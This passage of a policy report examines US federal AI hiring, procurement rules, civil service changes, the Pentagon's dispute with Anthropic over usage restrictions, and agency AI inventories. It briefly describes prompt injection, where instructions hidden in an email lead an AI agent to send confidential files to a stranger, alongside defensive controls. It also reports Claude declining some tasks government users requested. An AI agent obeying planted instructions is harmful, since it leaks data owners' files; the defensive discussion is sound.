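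OPM is also trying to bring more young people into ordinary federal jobs. *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a government-wide goal that at least 33 percent of outside hires be early in their careers. The older U.S. Digital Corps fellowship has also survived. At the graduation of its largest class so far, in July 2026, Kupor said the government "has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*).

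### Schedule F and the power to dismiss

A manager who expects to be stuck with a poor engineer for decades will hesitate to hire anyone, and AFPI argues that strong job protections have this effect. Trump created Schedule F by executive order in October 2020 to address this problem for staff in policy-related posts. Biden repealed it early the next year, and Trump revived it in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career. Staff on the schedule keep their career jobs but lose most of their protection against dismissal.

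Samuel Hammond defended the plan on the Statecraft panel, held before Trump's second term. He saw it as a way to clear out an administration that had become too rigid to build anything new, and to bring in people who knew how to run modern organisations. He denied wanting a return to the spoils system, the nineteenth-century practice of giving government jobs to political supporters. As a Canadian, he was used to parliamentary governments that could close ministries and start new ones. His example shows how quickly a government can reorganise itself, but the power to reorganise ministries is different from the power to dismiss an adviser for giving unwelcome advice.

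Jennifer Pahlka, who wrote *Recoding America* and is a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, approached the problem from the left. She agreed with Hammond that "you can't really run a government when you can't fire people." Managers can legally dismiss staff, she said, but the process takes so much time that they can do little else. She objected that Schedule F would leave this process unchanged for most employees and create no real system of accountability for the rest. She said it would also make it riskier for civil servants to tell their superiors what the science says. She also criticised the left for offering no credible reform.

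Pahlka's worry applies to AI. An agency hires technical experts partly to find out when a product doesn't work, and their findings may embarrass a political appointee who has already called it a success. Experts who can be dismissed at will have a reason to soften those findings. The government has also relied partly on job security to make up for lower pay, so weakening it may make recruitment harder. Hammond's side can reply that these protections have also kept bad managers in place, and that good engineers don't like working for them.

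The new schedule is smaller than the administration first planned. OPM's final rule took effect on March 9, 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics. Trump signed the order implementing it on June 3. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar 2026) describes a 229-page appendix that moved about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, down from an original estimate of 50,000. By OPM's count, 97 percent of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the General Schedule. Many of the people who direct technical work are that senior, though few Tech Force fellows are likely to be.

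Bednar found that the list leans towards internal management, including budgets, personnel and procurement. OMB, which has only 518 employees, placed 137 positions on it, while the Department of Agriculture, which has more than 74,000, placed 81. The list also includes epidemiologists and health scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose role in making policy is unclear from the appendix.

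The White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* defends the change on democratic grounds, arguing that an elected president must be able to remove policy-influencing officials for misconduct or poor performance. Kupor told reporters that the schedule was not a tool for large layoffs and that the government would judge each person on merit. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Civil Service Jolt Crafted With Eye on Legal Challenges* (2026), critics suggested that the administration also started small because senior posts are easier to defend in court, and a win would make it easier to add junior ones. An administration official said there were no immediate plans to expand the list but that Trump could change his mind.

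Several unions and campaign groups are suing. They argue that the schedule exceeds the president's powers under civil service law and takes away employees' job protections, which the law treats as a kind of property, without notice or a hearing. In one of the main cases, the Government Accountability Project and an association of federal retirees and employees filed a new complaint on June 24 (Protect Democracy, *Defending civil servants and their ability to work for the American people*, 2025, since updated). The case was still undecided in late October, when Justice Connection urged the court to settle it promptly in *OPM’s Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees’ Constitutional Rights* (2026). Until the court rules, people offered senior technical jobs covered by the schedule can't be sure how secure those jobs will be.

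The administration has also claimed a broader power to dismiss staff directly under Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the president's authority. A federal judge in New York rejected that claim in October 2026 (Wagner 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers*). In early December, another judge allowed a fired immigration judge to pursue a similar challenge (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). If higher courts accept the administration's argument, civil service protection could become unreliable even for employees who are not on a special schedule.

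Hiring has also become political. In May 2025, OPM told agencies to ask applicants for an essay on how they would help advance the president's policies. More than 70,000 job postings included the question, according to lawyers for the unions that challenged it. Anews' *US judge blocks Trump administrations loyalty question for job applicants* (2026) reports that a Boston judge halted its use in September, finding that it probably infringed applicants' freedom of speech. OPM had defended the question as optional. Nobody seems to have measured how many engineers it put off, but a government short of technical applicants had little to gain from asking programmers about executive orders.

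### What the cuts did to technical capacity

While OPM was designing the Tech Force, the government was losing technical staff much faster than the programme could replace them. By May 2026, more than 16,500 people in IT roles had left since Trump took office, according to OPM data reported by FedScoop. The 500 fellows at work in November equal about 3 percent of that number, and a full cohort of 1,000 would equal about 6 percent. The count includes people who left voluntarily, often with a financial incentive, and does not show their skills. Some may have been maintaining systems that the government should have retired years ago. Even so, a few hundred young engineers cannot quickly take over the work of thousands of people who knew how those systems worked.

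The administration also eliminated 18F, a GSA team that helped agencies build digital services, and turned the U.S. Digital Service, another team set up to improve government technology from within, into the U.S. DOGE Service. The temporary part of DOGE expired on July 4, 2026, but the renamed service was still operating in October, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*.

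Recent recruits were especially exposed because new federal employees are easier to dismiss during their probationary period, which can last up to three years. In early 2025, OPM directed agencies to fire about 25,000 of them. According to EPI's *OPM directs federal agencies to fire recently hired (probationary) employees*, a federal judge ruled that September that OPM had exceeded its authority, but he did not order agencies to take everyone back. Some had already returned during the case. The government appealed, arguing that it had acted lawfully and that the workers were "simply out of luck," as quoted in Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*.

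Many of the government's AI specialists were in this vulnerable group. Biden's hiring drive was expected to bring in about 250 people by the summer of 2024, with another 500 planned over the following year. At least a quarter of the AI listings that Brookings found dated from 2024 or later. Brookings could not establish how many of these specialists lost their jobs, so the damage to AI expertise is uncertain. The slowdown in recruitment is clearer. Between the start of 2025 and the report's publication in April 2026, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, about half as many as in 2024 alone.

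Supporters of the cuts believed that the old workforce was part of the problem. One DOGE official told an interviewer that the government had too little technical talent and needed to hire and empower more of it. Pahlka and AFPI make much the same complaint. On the Statecraft panel, Hammond had praised Elon Musk's method of removing parts from a product until it breaks, then putting back whatever proves necessary. On this view, an agency might do better with a small team of strong engineers than with a large department that mostly supervises contractors, and the Tech Force is the step where the government adds back the staff it needs.

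The order of events counts against that defence. An administration that wanted a younger, more technical workforce would have had good reason to protect its newest recruits, yet this one singled them out in the probationary firings because they were the easiest to remove. Musk's method also works better on machines than on staff, because an engineer can reinstall a part the same afternoon, while a dismissed specialist may have taken another job. Hiring replacements can also be slow. The Tech Force needed 11 months to put 500 people to work.

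## Buying AI

Good engineers can tell an agency which AI product is worth having, but the agency still has to buy it. In a White House (2025) announcement of new AI policies, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said that agencies had fallen further behind in adopting AI, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

The main rules for buying AI are in OMB memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which the office's director, Russell Vought, issued in April 2025. It replaced a Biden-era memo and aims to increase competition among suppliers, track more closely how well products work, and involve experts from across the agency earlier. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025, and to extensions of older contracts after that date. It does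 not cover the intelligence agencies, national security systems, or common products with AI features, such as a word processor that suggests text.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked at how such purchases go in practice. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), its auditors studied 13 purchases in depth: four each at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements from between September 2018 and February 2025, and also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department. All five agencies reported problems in the same six areas:

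- finding technical experts;
- securing rights over data and intellectual property;
- slow purchasing procedures;
- defining requirements and writing contract terms;
- testing products before and after signing;
- understanding prices and total costs.

GAO chose the 13 cases for variety, so they cannot show how common each problem is across government. All 44 agreements also predate M-25-22, so the study explains why agencies needed better rules but not whether the new ones work.

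### Deciding what to buy

An Army depot that repairs trucks might want software to forecast which parts will fail, so that mechanics can order replacements early. Because this is routine logistics, the purchase would normally fall under M-25-22, which would not cover a targeting system. The depot's buyers would have to consult colleagues who understand technology, security, privacy, law and budgets. They would also have to judge early whether the software might affect people's rights or safety, because that would trigger extra safeguards.

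The memo strongly encourages buyers to specify the result they want and leave the design to the supplier. The depot might ask for software that predicts most brake failures a month ahead, without saying what kind of model to use. Suppliers could then offer methods the depot had never considered, and the depot could test each one against that target.

Writing a good requirement takes expertise that many buyers lack. VA officials told GAO that they struggled to set criteria for choosing among bids for software that helps assess benefits claims. The Pentagon first funded Maven, which analyses images to identify possible military targets, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology as fast as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold suppliers accountable for weekly deliveries that the contracts had not clearly described. They are adding performance measures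 to the next contracts.

Congress tried to improve buyers' knowledge with the AI Training Act of 2022. AFPI notes that the resulting programme had fewer than 15,000 registrations in 2024, while the Pentagon alone has 186,000 purchasing staff. Even if every registration had come from a different member of that staff, the programme would have reached about 8 percent of them. AFPI wants Congress to make the training part of the certification purchasing staff already need, and to add lessons on how companies buy commercial software. That would raise attendance, but a short course won't teach a contract officer to judge a machine-learning model, so the depot would still need an engineer to help evaluate what it buys.

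### Money for software that keeps changing

The depot next needs the right kind of money. Congress divides Pentagon funds into categories, informally called "colors of money," which include research, procurement and maintenance. The division makes sense for a truck, which engineers design, the Army buys and mechanics then maintain. But a software company improves its model, sells access to it and fixes faults in the same week, often in the same update.

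Suppose the depot has $10 million for its forecasting software, divided like this:

| Category | Budget | Spent by March | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $2 million | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Procurement | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Maintenance | $3 million | $1 million | $2 million |

In March, the supplier releases a version that can also read inspection photographs. Adapting it to Army trucks would cost $1.5 million. The depot has $2.5 million left, but if its lawyers decide that the new feature counts as research, it can spend only $500,000 of that on the adaptation. If they call the work an update to an existing product, maintenance money will cover it. Either reading is defensible, and the depot may wait months for a ruling or for permission to move funds, by which time the supplier may have released another version.

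AFPI argues that this mismatch routinely delays software purchases for months and sometimes kills them. It wants Congress to let the Pentagon buy AI with a single, "colorless" fund. Since 2019, a small pilot known as BA-08 has let the Pentagon spend some research money on buying and maintaining software, and AFPI considers it a success.

With a single fund, the depot could pay for the photograph feature immediately. But the categories let members of Congress see whether an office is developing something new or maintaining an old product, and stop one without stopping the other. A single fund would need some substitute, such as regular reports on what the money bought and how well it worked.

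### Choosing a route to a contract

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a long rulebook for contracts. VA leaders told GAO that a FAR contract could take two years to award, partly because approval alone can take up to a year. They complained that at this pace agencies no longer buy innovation.

Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR in April 2025. The new version is supposed to keep only provisions that statutes require, that make the system simpler or more effective, or that protect the economy or national security. The council in charge of the FAR released new text part by part for agencies to adopt through their own guidance, leaving formal rulemaking for later. The new text generally directs agencies towards commercial products and existing government-wide contracts. A shorter rulebook should help newcomers especially, but it will not save the depot much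 time if the Army's own managers still take months to approve the purchase.

Using an existing contract is often quicker than signing a new one. GSA runs a catalogue of approved suppliers with prices already negotiated, and agencies can use it to order anything from office furniture to software. But an agency that orders from the catalogue has to accept its terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy AI that helps communities draft disaster plans, because a new contract would have missed its deadlines. As a result, FEMA could not require the supplier to run tests that would have improved the product after the sale.

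GSA's OneGov programme, launched in April 2025, extends this approach by negotiating deals for the whole government. By August, GSA had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots for $1 per agency for the first year. Agencies can try them with little financial risk, and small agencies with no negotiating power get the same offer as large ones.

The Pentagon has a faster option called Other Transaction Authority (OTA), which lets it sign technology agreements outside most of the FAR. In July 2025, it used OTA to sign agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. The depot could use OTA to pay for a prototype and then, under certain conditions, move straight to full production. Suppliers also don't have to set up the accounting systems that some government contracts require, which matters to a software company that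 has never sold to the government.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made OTA the default for buying AI, according to AFPI. AFPI wants Congress to extend OTA to civilian agencies that lack it. GAO has warned that OTA can reduce accountability and transparency. That risk matters more for an office that decides disability claims than for the depot, where a bad forecast means a truck waits for brakes. M-25-22 calls for more transparency in contracts for AI that affects people's rights. Congress could therefore reasonably extend OTA to prototypes in civilian agencies while keeping ordinary contracts for systems that help decide who gets benefits.

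### Security approval and contract terms

Even with a signed contract, the depot cannot use the software until an official formally accepts its security risks by granting an "authorization to operate." For cloud software, a government-wide programme called FedRAMP reviews a product's security once so that agencies can reuse the findings. The reviews have a reputation for being slow and expensive. In 2025, GSA began a redesign, FedRAMP 20x, that replaces much of the written evidence with automated checks. These checks also suit software that changes weekly, because a written description of its security soon goes out of date.

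AI agents, which can browse the web, run code and manage files with little supervision, are harder to approve. An attacker can hide instructions in an ordinary email, and an agent that reads it may send confidential files to a stranger. AFPI reports that some agencies have delayed or abandoned plans to use agents because they lack an authoritative guide to securing them. It wants NIST to write one with different levels of protection, so that an agent scheduling meetings would not need the same defences as one handling intelligence.

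The contract also has to settle each side's rights to the data and the system. M-25-22 requires agencies to stop suppliers from training their commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. Agencies must also secure the rights they need to keep using a system and to move to another supplier. When FEMA bought software that assesses storm damage from aerial photographs, it did not obtain certain data rights, so it could not share the results with the state and federal partners helping with the recovery.

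Prices can also surprise buyers. One company wanted around $300,000 per vehicle per year for AI targeting software in a new Army combat vehicle. The licences alone would have cost more than $500 million a year for the planned fleet, and the Army refused. GSA chose to pay by use for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several chatbots, because it expected most employees to use it only occasionally. An agency that pays by use avoids buying licences that sit idle, but its annual bill is harder to predict if the tool becomes popular.

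### Checking, renewing and leaving

Agencies need to keep checking AI after they buy it because both the model and the world change. If the Army introduces a new truck, forecasts based on old repair records may become less accurate, a problem known as model drift. M-25-22 therefore requires contracts to let agencies test a system regularly. When agencies run their own tests, they must use data that the supplier cannot see, so that the supplier can't tailor the system to the test. The memo also encourages agencies to make suppliers return to an earlier version if an update performs worse. It is less strict about testing before the award, which agencies must do only "to the greatest extent practicable," wording that a hurried agency could use to justify testing less.

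Before renewing, the depot should ask whether the software has saved more than it costs. VA retired a program that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. That was a sensible decision, but VA officials did not record any lessons from it, even though the department has several other AI projects on suicide prevention. FEMA officials kept no record of telling their supplier that its damage-assessment model had difficulty distinguishing between types of home.

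GAO studied AI purchases at four agencies and found that none systematically collected lessons from them, because their policies did not require it. M-25-22 had required GSA to build a website where agencies could share contract clauses, negotiated prices and advice, but officials at the four agencies said they were not prepared to contribute. Officials at all the agencies GAO examined said they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own. GAO recommended that each of the four require staff to collect lessons, and all of them agreed. This reform needs no new law and very little money, and is perhaps the cheapest available.

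Leaving a supplier is often harder than choosing one. After three years, the depot's repair records may be in the supplier's format, its mechanics may know only that software, and a replacement may need months of adaptation. Economists call this lock-in, and it lets the supplier raise the price. The $1 chatbot deals carry the same risk. If the price rose to even $20 a month per employee after the offer ended, an agency with 50,000 employees would go from paying $1 a year to paying $12 million a year. The agency could refuse, but by then its staff would have built their routines around the tool.

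Government-wide deals can also weaken competition. M-25-22 suggests that agencies favour suppliers that avoid exclusive discounts, bulk-pricing arrangements and other incentives to concentrate spending on one company. A nearly free offer to the entire government fits poorly with that advice, and few small companies could afford to match it. GSA reduced the danger by signing with several competitors.

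An agency can buy AI quickly without committing to it for long. A GSA official compared today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned against choosing the next AltaVista or Ask Jeeves. Maven's managers gave small contracts to several suppliers and tested their products before making larger purchases. The depot could likewise try two products for six months on its own repair records, and insist from the start on the right to take its data elsewhere. The trial would cost more than picking one product immediately, but much less than discovering in the third year that it had picked badly.

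### How much the government spends

Federal agencies' commitments to AI contracts grew from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026, according to *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza. The potential value of those contracts, if agencies used every option and order, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. The number of contracts grew more slowly, from 961 to 1,743, according to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, by Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026). That article puts the 2024 commitments at $355 million, but only $675 million fits the 966 percent increase that both publications report.

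The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 percent of the potential value, and Dawson and colleagues describe every other agency as a rounding error. That share probably exaggerates the military's lead, because potential value counts the ceilings of huge contracts that the Pentagon may never reach. Agencies across the government had committed less than 8 percent of the total potential value. The Pentagon accounts for about 76 percent of the number of contracts. The market research firm Deltek, using a different method in *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, put the Pentagon's share of commitments in those years at 72 percent. Deltek counted $5.6 billion in commitments across all agencies, or almost $1.9 billion a year, which shows how much these figures depend on what researchers classify as AI.

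Only 28 of 441 federal agencies had AI contracts in 2026, up from 23 in 2024. The offices that Samuel Hammond expects AI-generated claims to overwhelm are mostly civilian, so the money is not going to the offices that should get it first under his argument.

About 87 percent of suppliers hold only one or two contracts, which suggests healthy competition, but a few established firms, including Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton, dominate the total value. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, by the same three researchers, interprets the many small contracts as a sign that the government is still experimenting. If so, agencies still have time to avoid depending on a few companies.

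### Purchasing as regulation

A government that buys this much software can influence how companies design it without passing a law. In July 2025, Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." OMB put it into practice that December with memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo requires any large language model an agency buys to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

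A supplier must provide its rules for acceptable use, a summary of how the model works and what risks it carries, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency can ask for more, including the hidden instructions that shape a model's replies and the results of political bias tests. It can also ask about any changes the supplier made to comply with regulations from non-federal governments, such as American states or the European Union. If a supplier breaks the principles and refuses to fix the problem, the agency can terminate the contract.

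The memo is milder than the order's title suggests. Agencies should generally avoid demanding a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the memo exempts national security systems. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It sets no minimum score on any neutrality test, so much depends on how each agency interprets the supplier's documents. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo in the law and security publication Lawfare for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

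These rules bind only companies that want federal business, which is why conservatives who oppose AI regulation can support them. But a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for one customer, so a federal requirement could also change the models the public uses. A future administration could use similar rules to demand different values. Requirements that anyone can check, such as accurate answers and published instructions, would probably survive a change of president better than a contested idea of neutrality.

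### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon used its buying power much more forcefully in 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and six months later insisted on having it for "all lawful uses." Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

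On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. The designation affected much more than Anthropic's own contract, worth up to $200 million, because it also restricted what other military suppliers could do with Claude.

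The Pentagon argues that once it has acquired a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that a private supplier should not decide how the military operates. It also worries that a weapons or intelligence system that relies on Claude might refuse a task at a critical moment, because Anthropic can train its restrictions into the model. Claude had already declined some tasks that government users requested, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation.

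Anthropic replies that it stated its limits openly and that the government punished it for defending them in public. The company argues that Congress wrote the supply chain laws to stop hostile foreigners from sabotaging government systems, and that the Pentagon's reading would put every contractor at risk.

The Pentagon used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts have split. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as illegal retaliation. She found that Anthropic had no secret access to models running in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also noted that Hegseth had proposed forcing the company to supply its technology under a law meant for essential goods, days before he called it a threat. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic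 Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Anthropic won four of its five claims.

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's security concerns. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that contractors would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

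Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The exclusion remains in force while the request is pending.

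Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on November 20 that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the department did not use Claude for "war activities." Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's terms also prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. His account of the terms is broader than the two restrictions described in the court rulings.

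Judge Lin wrote that nobody disputes the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier. The courts have not finally decided whether it can also bar an American company from other contractors' defence work for refusing a contract term. A final win for the Pentagon would give it great leverage in every negotiation over terms of use. If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could still insist on "any lawful use" and turn away companies that refuse.

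But switching suppliers takes time. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran. M-25-22 tells agencies to plan for a change of supplier before they sign, and M-26-04 tells them to ask for a supplier's usage rules at the start. Neither memo is binding for national security systems, where the Pentagon most needed both precautions.

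## Putting AI to work in agencies and measuring the result

After an agency buys an AI system, its staff still have to find suitable work for it and check whether the work gets better. OMB's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), contains the instructions for this stage. It replaced the Biden administration's rules in April 2025 and directs agencies to remove bureaucratic requirements that hold back responsible use. Like its companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, it does not cover national security systems.

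### The procedure under M-25-21

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants AI to help with the long medical files that claimants send in. The agency must have a chief AI officer, who promotes AI and tracks where staff use it. An existing official, such as the chief information officer, can fill the role if they have significant AI expertise. A large agency also needs an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent, with members from offices such as budget, law, privacy and civil rights.

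The agency lists the project in its annual inventory of AI uses and decides whether the project is high-impact. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects rights or safety. A program that recommends rejecting a claim would normally qualify, even if an official signs the letter, but one that only finds the pages about a claimant's back injury might not, because the official still reads them and decides. The memo lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, including benefit decisions, medical diagnosis and the identification of criminal suspects. An official who disagrees in a particular case has to explain why in writing.

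For a high-impact use, OMB requires the agency to:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real conditions;
- write an impact assessment covering benefits, costs, data and risks to the public;
- monitor the system for falling performance and harm;
- train the staff who operate it;
- keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give affected people a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal;
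- collect feedback from users and the public where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document these safeguards, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. A small, short pilot is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it. The officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase risk or seriously obstruct critical work, but the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons.

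The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls chief AI officers "change agents and AI advocates," but they also decide when a safeguard can be waived, which is an awkward combination of duties. The person who reviews an impact assessment must not have helped develop the system, but still works for the agency that wants to use it. Public summaries of waivers are therefore an important check if someone outside the agency reads them.

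Most of these posts and boards have no basis in statute, so a later administration could abolish them with another memo. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to write them into law.

### When mail sorting needs clearance

Samuel Hammond thought the Biden-era rules required far too much checking. On the panel published as Statecraft's *How to build state capacity*, he complained that every government use of AI, including translation tools already in use, had to go through four consultations. He said that even the Postal Service apparently had to make sure its letter-routing system did not affect anyone's rights. He would have preferred a rule under which someone asks each chief AI officer, "What did you automate today?"

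People with different politics had raised the same problem. Stanford RegLab (2023), a group that works with agencies on data and AI, sent OMB comments on the draft rules, with Jennifer Pahlka among the signatories. The draft included a right to opt out of some AI systems. The signatories pointed out that the Postal Service cannot let individuals opt out of software that reads digits, a technique dating from 1965. They feared that "one-size-fits-all" procedures would delay document scanning and better search tools in the benefit systems that most needed them.

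The checks have a purpose. Software that misreads a postcode delays a letter, but a family may lose its benefits if similar software misreads the income on its application for food aid, and neither the family nor the caseworker may realise why. Automated systems in the Netherlands and Australia caused serious financial and psychological hardship, as Brookings recalls, and the Dutch failure contributed to the fall of a government. Someone has to ask what a system does before anyone can know that it is harmless, though for mail sorting one short form should be enough. Hammond's complaint is therefore a stronger argument against repeated consultation than against asking at all.

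Hammond (2023) was more moderate in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of AI* than he was on the panel. He suggested that the government evaluate the most common AI services once for all agencies, as it already does for the security of cloud software, so that agency boards could concentrate on custom systems. He was unsure whether the boards would speed up adoption or slow it down, and thought it depended on whether their members had reason to promote AI or to "police phantom risks" such as bias. Bias isn't unique to AI, as he says, but a biased program could handle all of an agency's claims, while a biased caseworker handles only a few hundred a year.

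M-25-21 addresses much of the complaint by reserving its safeguards for high-impact uses, so they shouldn't apply to ordinary mail sorting. Its guidance to agencies is otherwise mostly similar to Biden's, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, treats both memos as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into procedures agencies can follow.

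But the new threshold is narrower. Biden's rules covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, so a system could need safeguards without being a principal basis for the decision. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85 percent of those flagged under Biden kept a high-impact label. It also found that 32 lost it, including software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. Such software may never be the principal basis for an arrest, but a warning it ranks low may go unread for too long.

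Agencies also interpret the threshold differently. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the label from uses that were not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept it on uses that it described as not the sole basis for one. The Federation of American Scientists warns that such differences could make people's protection depend on which agency they deal with.

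### Necessary and unnecessary barriers

Older rules can obstruct even a use of AI that needs no special safeguards. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Dean Ball divided the obstacles to government AI into necessary and unnecessary ones, and gave examples only of the unnecessary ones: privacy rules, the Freedom of Information Act, purchasing procedures and fixed technology budgets.

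The budget problem is the easiest to fix. An agency that cuts 100 jobs costing $150,000 each frees $15 million in its staff budget. It might want to spend $2 million of that on AI to take over some of the work, but AI comes out of the technology budget, and Ball says agencies can't move money between the two. Congress could allow limited transfers and require agencies to report the results.

Records law involves a harder choice, between public access and officials' privacy. The Freedom of Information Act lets the public request government records, and Ball objects that these can include an official's exchanges with a chatbot. He thinks officials need to be able to ask a chatbot a naive question in private, as they can ask a colleague. When drafting the AI Action Plan, he asked chatbots to list every legal power available on an issue. That was a sensible use, but the list could embarrass the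 White House if a journalist published it.

Ball says the young staffers he knows all use AI for this kind of work, often through personal accounts. This defeats the purpose of both laws, because the public can't easily request a conversation the agency doesn't know about, and the agency no longer controls any confidential information in it. A better rule might treat exploratory chats like rough notes but require agencies to keep any exchange that shaped a decision about a member of the public. Privacy law should likewise let an agency use medical records to process a claim without opening them to every other office that has a chatbot.

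Another old law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, interferes with M-25-21 itself. The memo calls for feedback from the public, but under the Act an agency may need OMB's approval before sending out a survey. Brookings puts the wait at six to nine months, by which time the supplier may have replaced the model.

Ball expects government to remain slow, and suspects that most Americans want it that way. He disagrees with them but concedes that they may be wiser than he is.

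### What the inventories count

Federal agencies listed 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, according to Brookings. The number of agencies reporting any use rose from 21 to 41. About 12 percent of the 2025 uses (445) were high-impact. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the total, while the 11 small agencies that took part listed 60 uses between them.

The growth is probably real, though clearer reporting instructions explain some of it. But the number of uses is a poor measure of how much good they do. The Social Security Administration listed about 33 uses and Veterans Affairs roughly 370, but veterans don't necessarily get 11 times as much benefit from AI as pensioners do. A single program that halves the wait for a disability decision could do more good than 100 that clean up meeting notes.

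The entries also differ in kind. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical software, occasionally more than once, and others left it out. Nearly 60 percent of the uses with a stated stage of development were pilots or had not started. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and writing code. An agency where 50,000 people draft with a chatbot every day may therefore report that use once. The Defense Department doesn't have to report at all, although it holds most of the government's AI contracts.

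Agencies describe the "expected benefits" of each AI use on OMB's form, but the form has no field for the benefits they actually got. Adding one would be an easy improvement, because agencies already have to update their inventories every year.

The inventories have nevertheless exposed an important failure to report on safeguards. Agencies with a high-impact system in full use must state whether they tested it, assessed its effects, and set up monitoring and appeals. Brookings read the public entries and found that more than 85 percent of these systems lacked some of the required information. A blank field doesn't prove that an agency skipped the test, and agencies published these inventories before the April 2026 deadline for the safeguards themselves. But the systems were already operating, in areas such as health care and law enforcement, and the public could not tell whether anyone had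 checked them. Outside researchers could discover this only because the inventories are public, and OMB does not let agencies withhold an entry merely to avoid embarrassment.

### Secure agents and classified computers

Two technical shortages limit what agencies can do even with permission and money. One is a lack of guidance on securing AI agents against hidden instructions. The America First Policy Institute reports that CAISI has found that worries about agent security "hinder adoption today" in government.

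Training a model to ignore malicious instructions helps, but an agency should not rely on that alone. It can also add controls outside the model. Its network could block an AI agent from emailing anyone outside the agency, whatever the model tries to do, and its payment system could require a person to approve each transfer. AFPI argues that such automated controls can reduce the danger. Without official guidance, each security office has to choose its own controls.

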